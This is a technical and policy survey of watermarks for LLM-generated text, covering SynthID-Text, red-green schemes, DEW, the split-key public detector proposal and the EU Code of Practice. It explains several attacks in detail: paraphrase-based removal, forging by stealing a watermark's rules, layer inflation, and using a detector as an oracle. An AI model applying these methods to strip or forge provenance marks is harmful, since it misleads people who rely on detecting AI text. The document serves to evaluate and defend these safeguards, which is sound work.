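Stealing exploits one family of schemes, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) claim in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can be strong. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without seriously degrading the text. They accept that weak watermarks, which resist only certain kinds of change, are possible and useful, for instance to keep AI-generated text out of training data.

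"Watermarks in the Sand" starts from the observation that an attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of a text. A student who wants to hand in an essay, for example, can use any essay that would get the same grade. The attacker starts with the watermarked text and makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words. If the result answers the prompt at least as well, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it. After enough steps, the text is a random member of the set of good answers. Watermarked texts have to be a small part of that set, because otherwise the detector would flag too many human texts. The final text is therefore almost certainly unwatermarked, whatever the scheme, and the attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

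The proof assumes a judge that can tell whether a text is still good enough, and a way of changing the text that often preserves quality and reaches the rest of the good answers reasonably fast, a property called rapid mixing. Zhang and colleagues argue that the watermarked model itself can serve as the judge, because checking work is easier than producing it, and they expect both assumptions to become more realistic as models improve.

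They support that expectation with a thought experiment. Someone could ask a very capable model for an answer that also satisfies an arbitrary mathematical condition, so strict that only one good answer meets it. The model would then have no choice of words in which to hide a watermark. At the time of writing, in November 2023, models couldn't do the necessary calculation.

A removal attack tested on Llama-2-7B lowered the average z-score for the red-green scheme from 6.2 to 1.6 and also removed two other watermarks. GPT-4 compared the attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, and the average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09. This is a small loss of quality, but the comparison covered only texts for which the attack had succeeded.

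### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked both assumptions. They couldn't calculate the mixing speed directly because there are far too many possible texts. Instead, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one step by step, and asked a language model which of the two the altered text had come from. If the text had mixed, the model could only guess. In 4,555 tests, after 100 to 1,000 steps depending on the method, Llama-3.1-70B identified the right source 98.8% of the time, and stronger models identified it in the remaining tests.

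The assumption about the judge held up no better. The team tested automatic judges against 795 human comparisons of altered texts with their originals, and the best judge had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, of 77%. Such errors add up over hundreds of steps, letting the text get worse if the judge is too lenient or blocking good changes if it is too strict. The team also doubts that every good answer can be reached from every other. Turning a good story about one set of characters into a good story about another in small steps, for example, means passing through some muddled drafts.

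They then ran the attack on three watermarks, including the red-green scheme, using seven ways of changing the text. On average, it removed the watermark from 26% of the texts. Ten volunteers compared a sample of the successes with the originals and judged 60% of the altered texts to be worse, which lowers the success rate to about 10%.

These results show that the theorem doesn't describe current attacks, but they are less informative about whether watermarks are safe. Rapid mixing is enough to guarantee removal, but an attack can succeed without it. For example, a story about a lighthouse keeper can lose every trace of a watermark and still be recognisable as the same story, because the watermark is in the choice of words. As with TAR, the average also hides the most effective attacks. After the volunteers' review, the best method for each watermark succeeded 49% of the time against one,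 23% against the red-green scheme and 18% against the third. If a volunteer had to choose between two equally good texts, the attacked one would sometimes lose by chance, although ties counted in the attack's favour.

Rewriting the whole text in one go is a simpler and much more effective attack. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write watermarked answers, averaging 360 tokens, to 1,000 questions, and a smaller model from the same family rephrase them. With no information about the watermark, the smaller model removed the red-green pattern from 90% of the answers, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The meaning changed little by an automatic measure, though no people judged the quality of the rewrites. But the attack used the kind of weaker public model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind.

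The same table in the ETH paper seems to contradict this, since it shows DIPPER removing the watermark from only 26% of texts with the original scheme. Length probably explains most of the difference. If rewriting leaves 32% of the words green when chance would give 25%, a 360-word text has a z of 3.1 and escapes detection, while a 1,000-word text has a z of 5.1 and is caught. The designers' claim about removal therefore holds up better for long documents, as long as no attacker has stolen the rules, but fails for the typical chatbot answer.

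### Catching the forger

Forging a watermark is harder than removing it, because the attacker has to learn the watermark's rules first. In tests by Milis and colleagues, plain rephrasing put a red-green watermark into unmarked human text only 0.4% of the time, hardly more often than chance. That figure doesn't cover attackers who first collect watermarked answers, as the ETH team did.

Some of the ETH researchers later found a weakness in their own attack. A thief can reliably place green words only after word sequences that appeared in the stolen sample, and has to guess elsewhere, whereas the company's model has the key and favours green words everywhere. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) therefore score each word in a suspicious text by how likely a thief is to have seen the sequence it appears in, then calculate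 the correlation between those scores and the words' colours. In a genuine text the correlation should be near zero. Multiplying it by the square root of the text's length gives a test statistic that behaves like z. A correlation of 0.1 gives 2 in a 400-word text, which is weak evidence of forgery, and 5 in a 2,500-word text, which is strong evidence.

Genuine text can also have some correlation, because very common phrases often allow only one next word. The boost has little effect there, so green words are scarcer in the phrases a thief would know best. To allow for this, the company can have its own model continue the first 25 words of the suspicious text, then compare the continuation's correlation with that of the suspicious text.

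Gloaguen and colleagues report that the test works against every kind of forger that learns from a collection of watermarked text, and that its probability of detecting a forgery can be made as close to 1 as desired if the text is long enough. A company can also pool several texts from the same source. The test is less useful for a single short post, which is a likely form for a libellous forgery. An attacker can also evade it by changing a few words in a watermarked answer, for example by inserting a "not", because nearly all of the text still comes from the company's model and the change is too small to affect the statistics much.

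The test also needs the secret key, so only the company can run it. If the ordinary detector flagged a text, a newspaper would have to take the company's word that the text was a forgery. Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, propose a way to make detection public without revealing the watermark's rules to attackers. The model uses one of two keys, chosen at random, for each word. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. In a genuine text both keys should give about the same score, but a forger who tunes a text against the public detector raises only the public score, so the gap between the scores reveals the forgery.

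When the detector had no secret half and showed attackers the colour of every word, their success in forging the red-green watermark by rephrasing rose from 0.4% to 79%. When it answered only yes or no, forgery success rose to 1% and removal success rose from 90% to 96%. The split-key method was built mainly for a different kind of watermark. On that kind, the strongest forgeries passed the detector on almost all texts, but the imbalance test caught most of them.

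### Watermarking the meaning

All the red-green schemes in the ETH table hash exact words, so a synonym breaks the pattern. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, describe DEW, one of several newer schemes that depend on meaning instead. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or passage, so that similar meanings have similar numbers. DEW computes one embedding for the recent text and one for each candidate word, scrambles both with secret random matrices, and raises or lowers the candidate's score according to how well the two scrambled lists align:

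b = λ · tanh(g√n · cos(p_T, p_C))

Here b is the amount added to the word's score, p_T and p_C are the scrambled embeddings of the word and the recent text, and n is the length of each embedding. The constant g sets how sharply b responds to the alignment, and λ is the most b can add or subtract. If "tired" gets a boost of 1.5 at some position, "exhausted" will get a similar one, and the boosts will shift only slightly if someone rewords the preceding sentence. In a red-green scheme the two words' colours would be unrelated.

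Schäfer and colleagues report that, of the schemes they compared, theirs was the easiest to detect after translation and was competitive after paraphrasing. One rival that works on whole sentences took about twelve times as long as theirs to generate text. These are the designers' own tests, and translation and paraphrasing are attacks that don't depend on how the watermark works.

DEW's embedding models may be public, as Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge, so its protection depends on keeping the two random matrices secret. The matrices are the same for every sentence, and DEW treats similar contexts alike, so each stolen answer might reveal something about many contexts at once. That could make theft easier than with Sum, where almost every combination of three words has its own list. Resistance to rewording may again weaken secrecy, this time through the embeddings. Someone with a large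 collection of DEW's output could test this by trying to estimate how the matrices map one set of embeddings onto the other.

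## SynthID-Text: a deployed watermark tested by outsiders

In May 2024 Google DeepMind announced SynthID-Text, a watermark for answers from the Gemini app and website. It is the first text watermark that a company is publicly known to have used on a large scale. Dathathri, See and colleagues described it in *Nature* that October. Outsiders have since found it much harder to forge than the red-green schemes, but easier to remove.

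### Choosing a word by tournament

Without a watermark, a model picks each word at random, weighted by the words' probabilities. SynthID-Text draws several candidates the same way and makes them compete in knockout rounds. The secret key and the preceding words, usually four, determine a random-looking bit, 0 or 1, for every word in every round. In each match, a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin flip settles ties.

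Suppose the text so far is "The soup was a little", and the model gives "hot" a probability of 50%, "salty" 30% and "thin" 20%. A two-round tournament needs four candidates, and the draw produces "hot", "salty", "thin" and "hot" again. In the first round the bit is 0 for "hot" and 1 for the other two words, so "salty" beats one "hot" and "thin" beats the other. In the second round the bit is 1 for "thin" and 0 for "salty", so "thin" wins and the model writes it.

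The effect of one round on a word's probability is easy to calculate:

p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)

Here p(x) is the word's probability before the round, g(x) is its bit, and G is the total probability of all words whose bit is 1. In the first round, G is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so "hot" falls to 25%, "salty" rises to 45% and "thin" rises to 30%. If "hot" has bit 1 in the second round, "thin" ends at 43.5%, "hot" at about 36% and "salty" at about 20%.

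After four other words the bits would be different, and "thin" could just as easily lose. Averaged over all possible bits, g(x) and G both equal one half, so every word keeps its original probability. Google calls this mode non-distortionary. A red-green boost makes unlikely words more common on average. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary mode, with a stronger watermark and slightly worse text, but *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) reports that Google's current version doesn't use it.

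The guarantee would fail if the same four-word sequence appeared twice in one answer, because the bits would be the same both times. SynthID-Text therefore leaves a word unmarked when the four words before it repeat an earlier sequence in that answer.

The default is 30 rounds, which would require drawing about a billion candidates for each word. Software can avoid drawing them by applying the formula 30 times or using an equivalent shortcut. The winner still depends partly on chance. *MirrorMark* (2026), which proposes another watermark, contrasts this with an earlier scheme by Scott Aaronson that always gives the same answer to the same prompt under the same key.

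### Two ways to read the watermark

A detector with the key can recompute the bits of every word in a text. The simpler detector takes their average, the mean score. Someone who doesn't know the key picks words without regard to their bits, so unmarked text should average 0.5, and watermarked text should average more. For a text of T words and m rounds, the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate is

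0.5 + 2.33 / (2√(mT))

With 200 words and 30 rounds this is 0.515. The margin is small, but the average covers 6,000 bits.

The size of the signal depends on how much choice the model had. Let C be the chance that two random draws from the model produce the same word. For the soup it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The winner's bit is 1 three times out of four on average when the two candidates in a match are different words, but only half the time when they are the same word, because then the match changes nothing. The winner's average bit is therefore (3 − C)/4, or 0.655 here. If one word has a probability of 99%, C is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, so the watermark almost disappears. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next in the title.

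The mean score counts bits from forced and free choices equally, but the Bayesian detector weighs them differently. It compares how likely the bits are with and without the watermark, then converts the result into a probability. With a C of 0.38, each 1 multiplies the odds of a watermark by 0.655/0.5, or 1.31, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.69. At that C, 100 bits with 66 ones would raise even odds to about 180 to 1. With a C of 0.98, each bit changes the odds by only about 1%.

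The detector doesn't run the model, so it has to learn how much choice to expect in each round. The user trains it on watermarked answers and unmarked text. Training makes it more accurate than a mean score, but its false positive rate then depends on the training examples, while the rate for a mean score can be calculated from coin-flip probabilities.

### What Google claimed

The *Nature* paper claimed that SynthID-Text detects more watermarked text than earlier methods, leaves quality unchanged and adds negligible computation. The detection tests used publicly available models. According to Omidi and colleagues, the Bayesian detector caught 85% of 400-token answers by Gemma-7B at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. It caught at most about 30% of 50-token texts.

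The quality test was much larger and used Gemini itself. Google served watermarked answers to part of its traffic and collected about 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's summary, neither users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nor people's side-by-side comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Such ratings can miss small changes, but the scale makes a large loss of quality unlikely. The ratings don't measure how well the detector works on Gemini's text.

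Google also published the watermark's limits. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) said that the text watermark performs well after cropping, small edits and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. It added that the technique "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries". In October, in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, didn't include resistance to attack among the three properties he said a watermarking tool should have, which were that it doesn't change the content's meaning or quality, is accurate, and runs efficiently at a large scale.

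In the paper's supplement, paraphrasing lowered the AUROC for 1,000-token texts to about 0.7. If the scores of paraphrased watermarked texts and unwatermarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 6% of the paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate.

### Where companies use it

Google open-sourced the method in October 2024 so that other developers could watermark text with their own keys. For two years, its documentation named only the Gemini app and website as places where Google watermarked its own text. In August 2026, a European game developer asked on Google's developer forum whether text from the Gemini API, the service for programmers, was also watermarked. A Google representative first said no, then posted a correction saying that it was. Google later said in the thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, that it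 doesn't publish the dates when it began watermarking each model's text.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would also carry a version of SynthID-Text, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models too, and says that the watermark appears even when customers reach Claude through other companies' cloud services. On some of the older models, the watermark may be missing if the customer changes the default sampling settings.

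An outsider can't easily check any of this. Google says it has no public tool for detecting the watermark in text from its hosted models, and its detection portal accepts only images, video and audio. The open-source detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Anthropic offers its detector privately to some businesses and to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

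### The tests in Zurich

Two months after the *Nature* paper, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of the ETH Zurich group ran their existing attacks on SynthID-Text (*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, 2024). They used a local copy of Llama-2-7B with the published default settings because the Gemini app wasn't suitable for thousands of similar prompts. The results are therefore about the published method, not directly about Gemini.

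They first checked whether a customer could tell that a model had a watermark, and a test designed for red-green schemes detected it with great confidence. SynthID-Text preserves word frequencies only on average over many contexts. The same four preceding words always give the same bits, so in the soup example "thin" would come up 43.5% of the time whenever that context recurred. The test looks for this kind of consistent preference. The attacker has to estimate the number of preceding words correctly, because an overestimate makes the prompts repeat a context, which switches the watermark off. Google and Anthropic have announced their watermarks, so discovering one does them little harm, though it could matter to a company that wanted to keep its watermark secret.

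SynthID-Text held up much better against forgery. The team started with a red-green scheme and added SynthID-Text's features one at a time, applying its stealing attack, which learns which tokens a watermark favors from a sample of answers. It judged success as before, by text quality and by a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Version of the watermark | Answers the attacker collected | Forgeries that succeed (%) |
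|---|---|---|
| Red-green scheme with a shorter context | 30,000 | 82 |
| With four preceding words | 30,000 | 15 |
| With tournament sampling added | 30,000 | 9 |
| Full SynthID-Text, which skips repeated contexts | 30,000 | 4 |
| Full SynthID-Text | 90,000 | 15 |
| Full SynthID-Text, Bayesian detector | 90,000 | 5 |

The longer context accounted for most of the resistance to forgery, because it gives the attacker far more combinations of words to learn. Tournament sampling helped because the attack assumes that every green word gets the same boost, while a tournament favours words by varying amounts. When the team added tournament sampling to the scheme with a shorter context, forgeries fell from 82% to 30%. Skipping repeated contexts removed some of the watermark from the attacker's sample, so the attacker learned less from each answer.

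The Bayesian detector resists forgery for another reason. It is trained on one model's answers, so it partly recognises that model's style as well as the watermark, and a forger normally uses a different model. Jovanović and colleagues also ran their forgery test on 2,000 attempts, and it could distinguish forgeries from genuine watermarked text when it had enough text to examine.

SynthID-Text did better in outside tests than any defence in the earlier cases, but the attack wasn't adaptive. Jovanović and colleagues say they did not try to optimise it for SynthID-Text, and they left open whether a tailored or distillation-based attack would do better. *DITTO* (2025) reported highly effective forgeries of SynthID-Text by distillation from the watermarked model's output. It tested this on one set of writing prompts, and its claim needs to be checked against the ETH criteria.

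### Why paraphrasing works so well

SynthID-Text did badly in the same tests when the attacker only wanted to remove the watermark. The ETH team used DIPPER to paraphrase watermarked answers averaging 1,000 tokens. More than 90% of the SynthID-Text answers became good paraphrases that the detector no longer flagged, compared with 2% for SelfHash and 26% for the original red-green scheme. When the team first used stolen answers to learn which tokens the watermark favors, the rate for SynthID-Text rose to nearly 100%.

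The main cause is again the longer context, since one replaced word can remove the signal at five positions. Replacing a random fifth of the words removes SynthID-Text's signal at about 67% of positions (1 − 0.8⁵). Tournament sampling seemed to weaken the watermark a little further, but every version with a longer context lost it more than 90% of the time, so the size of this effect is unclear from the comparison.

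*How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) gives a small example of how editing affects the score. The sentence "The weather today is cold and grey" scores 16 of a possible 21 points over three rounds, or 2.3 per word. Changing "today" to "now" and "grey" to "overcast" lowers this to 12 points, or 1.7 per word, below the example's threshold of 2. For simplicity, the example keeps the other words' points the same, but in the real scheme the new word "now" would also change the bits of "is", "cold" and "and".

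Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, and that a complete rewrite with every word replaced will. Both statements may be true, but neither covers the most important case, a paraphrase that keeps many of the original words. DIPPER paraphrases this way, and in the ETH tests it removed the SynthID-Text watermark nearly every time. Anthropic may have chosen different settings for its version, so Claude's watermark might hold up better or worse.

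*Vaporizer* (2026) reports that its best paraphraser succeeded against SynthID-Text only 14% of the time, which seems to contradict the ETH result. But it counts an attack as successful only if the mean score falls below 0.5. About half of unwatermarked texts score above that, so even an attack that removed the watermark completely would succeed only about 50% of the time. A text that scored 0.505 would escape a real detector but still count as a failed attack.

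Whether the removal result is a break depends on which of Google's claims it is compared with. Google had said that thorough rewriting would defeat the watermark and had published the AUROC of 0.7, so the ETH team confirmed a disclosed weakness. The team's number is more useful because Google's supplement gave no detection rate for the paraphrases and did not measure their quality. However, Google had also described the watermark as performing well under "mild paraphrasing", without saying where mild paraphrasing ends.

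### Pasting, translation and SynGuard

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tried a wider range of changes, including gentler paraphrasing than the ETH team's. They also proposed SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text with a watermark based on meaning. SynGuard adds two sets of scores to the model's own, one from tournament sampling and one that depends on the meaning of the preceding text. Its detector computes

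s = δ × (s_meaning + 1)/2 + (1 − δ) × s_bits

where s_bits is the mean score, s_meaning runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well each word fits the preferences of the meaning-based watermark, and δ sets the balance between them. If a paraphrase brings the mean score back to 0.5, the other half can still reveal the watermark.

The tests used a small model with 1.3 billion weights, and 200 watermarked and 200 human texts of 200 tokens each.

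| Change to the text | SynthID-Text: caught / wrongly flagged (%) | SynGuard: caught / wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Synonyms, up to 70% of words | 82 / 3.5 | 96 / 3 |
| Pasted into ten times as much human text | 100 / 43.5 | 98.5 / 22.5 |
| Light DIPPER paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5 / 23 | 90 / 5 |

Han and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test to get the best F1 score, so the false positive rate changes from row to row. At a fixed 1% false positive rate, the detection rates in the last two rows would be much lower. An F1 score can also make a weak detector look better than it is. A detector that flagged every text in this balanced set would score 0.67, while SynthID-Text scored 0.71 on texts translated into Chinese and back, a problem Google had warned about.

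The synonym result looks too good for 70% of the words to have changed. If that many had changed at random, only about 0.2% of positions would have kept all five words they depend on, leaving almost nothing to detect. The attack uses a language model to fill each gap with the most likely word, which is probably often the original one. The real share of changed words was therefore probably much lower, so the result doesn't show that SynthID-Text survives heavy substitution.

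SynGuard raised the F1 score by 11.1% on average, but text generation took about twice as long. Its added scores also make the model favor some words, so it no longer guarantees that every word keeps its original probability on average. Han and colleagues offer a proof that forgery is very unlikely, but it assumes that a forger's words are unrelated to both halves of the watermark. A forger who learns from stolen answers is trying to produce words that are related to the watermark, and Han and colleagues tested only removal attacks.

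### The layer inflation attack

Omidi and colleagues analysed the two detectors mathematically and built an attack on the mean score. They also proved that the watermark is easiest to detect by mean score when its bits are 1 exactly half the time, which supports Google's choice of that proportion.

Their main theorem concerns the number of rounds, which they call layers. Each round tends to leave fewer different words in the tournament. Once every surviving candidate is the same word, further rounds can't affect the choice, and their bits are random. A mean score still counts those bits, so adding rounds improves detection at first and then worsens it. Suppose a 100-token text averages 0.548 over 30 rounds, and another 30 rounds add only random bits. The average falls to 0.524, while the 1% threshold falls only from 0.521 to 0.515. In their tests on Gemma-7B, the share of texts detected rose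 from 4% with one round to 88% with 28 rounds, then dropped to 1% with 100 rounds.

In the layer inflation attack, the attacker tries to exploit this from outside. For each word, the attacker samples the next word from the watermarked model many times, then runs another tournament among the samples using random bits the attacker generates. Omidi and colleagues added five rounds and attacked 1,000 texts that the detector had caught. After the attack, the detector caught 5% of the texts from a GPT-2 model, 1% from Mistral-7B and none from Gemma-7B. The average score fell from 0.548 to 0.486, below the threshold of 0.515.

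The theorem doesn't explain this result. It applies when the developer adds rounds and the detector averages over them, but an attacker can't change which rounds the company's detector reads. The attacker's extra rounds should also be fair on average, for the same mathematical reason that SynthID-Text doesn't distort the model's choices. The winning word should then carry about as many of the company's 1s as any other word the watermarked model might have written. Even if the detector did average in five rounds of coin flips, the score would fall only to about 0.541. A score of 0.486 is lower than unmarked text should get, which suggests that something else in the experiment affected it. The code is public, so another team could investigate the cause.

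Even if the attack works, few people would have a reason to use it. Five extra rounds need 32 requests for every word, so a 300-word answer would take 9,600 requests, each to continue a half-finished text. Someone using the Gemini app can't realistically do that. A programmer with API access could, but running one pass of a free paraphraser is far easier, and the ETH team had already shown that it works.

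The Bayesian detector does better in the analysis. Omidi and colleagues prove that its detection rate levels off as rounds increase and never falls, because it learns that the late rounds carry no information and gives them almost no weight. Their tests with different numbers of rounds support this, but they report results for the attack itself only for the mean score. The ETH team ran most of its tests with a detector that weights the rounds instead of taking a plain average, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* tells users of the open-source version to train a detector for each set of keys. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a conference version of the work by Omidi, Dong and Wang, claims in its summary to "completely break" SynthID-Text. That claim is too broad for an attack on the simplest of several ways to read the watermark. Whether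 the attack affects Gemini depends on how Google scores its own text, and outsiders can't test that without access to Google's detector.

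## Who does the testing, and what the rules require

Google offers no public tool for detecting the watermark in Gemini's text, so outsiders have had to test SynthID-Text on copies they ran themselves. Researchers who attacked unlearning and tamper resistance usually had the original defended models. RMU's designers published their altered Zephyr-7B, TAR's designers released two checkpoints, and the TamperBench team got five defended models directly from the groups that made them.

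Testing the original defended model, as Qi's group did when it broke TAR, rules out the objection that the testers trained the defence badly. That objection does apply to the version of SEAM that Kuo's group trained itself.

A text watermark is easier to copy than a defended model. The designers usually publish the algorithm, and anyone can run it on an open-weight model with their own key. But testing a copy evaluates the method, not the settings a company chose, and those settings can determine the result. In the ETH Zurich tests, most of SynthID-Text's resistance to forgery came from its longer context, meaning the number of preceding words the watermark uses. If a company doesn't disclose its watermark's context length, outsiders can't tell how far those results apply to it.

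The next test may concern ChatGPT. In a 5 October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI extended its marking work to text in the European Union. The method, textGrain, preserves the model's word probabilities on average, as SynthID-Text does. OpenAI published a technical report on it, so outsiders should be able to build a copy and attack it. Milis and colleagues mention textGrain in their paper on public detectors, but the paper came out within days and they had no time to test it.

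### What a public detector gives away

If a company published its detector, people could check a suspicious text without guessing, and researchers could check the company's claim. Companies hold back because attackers could also use the detector to see whether an attack is working. In 2024, while OpenAI was debating whether to release a text watermark, it feared that developers would reverse-engineer it and build tools against it, the journalist Andrew Tarantola reported.

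Milis and colleagues measured how much an attacker would gain. They worked mainly with a watermark called Gumbel-max. The secret key and the preceding words give every possible next word a random-looking number r between 0 and 1, and the model writes the word with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the word's probability. Suppose "hot" has a probability of 50% and an r of 0.3, "salty" has 30% and 0.6, and "thin" has 20% and 0.9. The three values are 0.09, 0.18 and 0.59, so the model writes "thin". Over many contexts, each word still wins as often as its probability says it should. The detector adds up −log(1 − r) for all the words in a text. Unmarked text averages 1 per word, while "thin" contributes 2.3.

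The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a version with two keys when the company published both. The detector's false positive rate was 1 in 1,000.

| Attacks that succeed (%) | No detector to consult | Detector answers yes or no | Detector gives a score for every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing the text | 82.0 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| Removal by replacing a tenth of the words | 6.7 | 8.4 | 97.8 |
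| Forgery by rephrasing the text | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Forgery by replacing a tenth of the words | 0.1 | 0.1 | 48.3 |

Publishing word scores would let an attacker strip the watermark by changing one word in ten, or plant it in a stranger's writing about half the time. Reporting a single p-value for the whole text (the probability that unmarked text would score as high) is nearly as bad, because an attacker can estimate a word's score by changing the word and seeing how much the p-value changes.

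A detector that answers only yes or no is much safer. It barely helps a forger, and it helps someone removing the watermark mainly by telling them when to stop. Rephrasing the text already removes the watermark most of the time, so a yes-or-no detector adds little to the company's existing risk.

Under the split-key proposal, the company would publish only one of the two keys. Its private check first combines both scores to decide whether the text is watermarked. Then it looks at the gap between them:

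T = S_pub − S_priv

S_pub and S_priv are the text's total scores under the public and private keys. If nobody has tampered with the text, the difference between a word's public and private scores is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of these differences at random 50,000 times and counts how often the new total is at least as large as T. If a text had only ten words and the public score was higher for all ten, only one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would give a total that large. That is a probability of about 0.001, so the company would have good reason to suspect a forgery.

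This leaves the public with a weaker detector, because one key carries only half the signal. When an attacker without a detector simply rephrased the watermarked texts, the public key missed 92.3% of them, while the two keys together missed 82.0%.

Milis and colleagues also attacked their own defence. Their adaptive attacker knows about the private check and pushes the public score only moderately past the threshold. When the detector reported scores, the best such forger got 44.7% of texts past both checks by replacing words. The paper's ethics statement says the private test catches most informed forgeries, including adaptive ones, but the figure for this attacker was only about 55%. Adaptive rephrasing removed the watermark 98.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for an attacker with no detector, a gain that the paper calls slight. When the detector answered only yes or no, the adaptive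 attacker did no better overall than one with no detector. The case for a public detector therefore holds if it gives only yes-or-no answers, but is much weaker if it reports scores.

Splitting the key also limits what outsiders can check. They could measure how often the public half misses marked text or flags human writing, but the forgery test needs the private key. A person accused because of a forged text would therefore still depend on the company that made the watermark.

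A digital signature would avoid the dilemma, since only the key's owner can produce it but anyone can verify it. Milis and colleagues review attempts to embed signatures in text. One approach fails unless an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and another is impractical to build where the model has little choice of words.

Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, complain that many watermark proposals never specify who may check for a mark. Their proposal starts from the fact that someone trying to detect a bot often controls part of what the bot reads. For example, a person chatting with a suspected bot writes half of the conversation, and could use that half to trigger a mark they know how to find. This could work for conversations, but not for a finished essay.

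### What the EU's code requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out measures for meeting these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with Article 50 either way. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, those that don't sign bear the burden of showing that their own methods are adequate.

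The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), systems on the market before that date have until 2 December to comply, and signatories must make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

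The Code requires two layers of marking for images and most other media, but only a watermark for plain text, which can't carry hidden data about its origin. Very short texts are exempt. Texts longer than 200 tokens need a watermark even though, according to the Code, it may be less reliable than in a very long text. Google's own tests of SynthID-Text support this, so detectors will probably miss texts just over 200 tokens more often than long ones.

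The drafters judged that detectors which look for AI writing without a watermark were too immature to satisfy the law, and made them optional. A company may also keep a record of what its model wrote, as Krishna's team proposed, but can't rely on that record alone.

The Code requires signatories to make their marking robust to typical processing, including swapped synonyms, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing and repeated translation. For malicious removal and copying, signatories only have to make sure that someone assesses resistance. Both duties apply only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code sets no maximum error rate. A free paraphraser can remove SynthID-Text, but a company using that watermark could argue that nobody has a better one, and it's hard to say how a regulator would respond.

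The company does its own testing, which it must do before launch and regularly afterwards, using its own benchmarks until regulators recognise common ones, as Tech Policy Press also notes. Signatories "may" bring in independent experts to attack their marking, and the Code defines "may" as optional. The company also chooses which attacks count as plausible threats and judges its own results. RMU and TAR first looked strong under the same arrangement.

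Companies must let independent researchers use their detectors for free and without request limits. A company may close its text detector to the general public while text watermarks remain unreliable, but verified researchers keep their access. For the first time, a team like the one in Zurich could paraphrase text from Gemini or Claude and test whether the company's actual detector still flags it.

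It isn't clear how this will work in practice. The Code also encourages companies to fight attackers with measures such as rate limits, and a researcher probing a detector sends much the same queries as an attacker. Signatories may not put tools on the market whose purpose is to circumvent the marking, or promote their use. Meta has signed, and most of Milis's team works there. The team plans to release its experiment code. A test of a watermark presumably has a different purpose from a commercial removal tool, but the sentence on circumvention tools contains no explicit exception for research.

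A company that hears of a well-supported weakness from outside has to follow it up, so an independent break now has some legal weight. National regulators can also ask for the company's documentation and for access to its marking and detection systems, but the public gets less information. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for public summaries of test results in its comments on the second draft. The final text requires companies to "test and report", but the testing measure doesn't specify who receives the reports.

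### Watermarks as evidence

California's AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 in 2024, has stricter wording and requires a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Its marking duties cover images, video and audio, not text, though people sometimes cite it in arguments about text watermarks. No text watermark that outsiders have tested would come close to meeting its standard.

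Courts may face the question anyway, for example when someone sues over a defamatory text or a school expels a student. In a July 2026 study, researchers scored three text watermarks as legal evidence. Two were red-green schemes, the original version and Unigram, and the third was an open-source implementation of SynthID-Text. The researchers applied the *Daubert* test, which American federal courts use to decide whether to admit expert evidence. Judges ask whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use and whether specialists accept it. No watermark satisfied more than two of these five factors.

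The researchers ran 846 paraphrases, which removed the watermark from every text that the red-green detectors had detected beforehand and from 98.3% of those that the SynthID-Text detector had. But before any attack, the detectors had missed 70% of the texts for the original red-green scheme, 83% for Unigram and 80% for SynthID-Text. The red-green scheme's designers had detected nearly all of theirs. The study probably used shorter or more predictable texts, or weaker settings. It also used only 15 prompts for each method. The researchers limit their conclusion to the configurations they tested.

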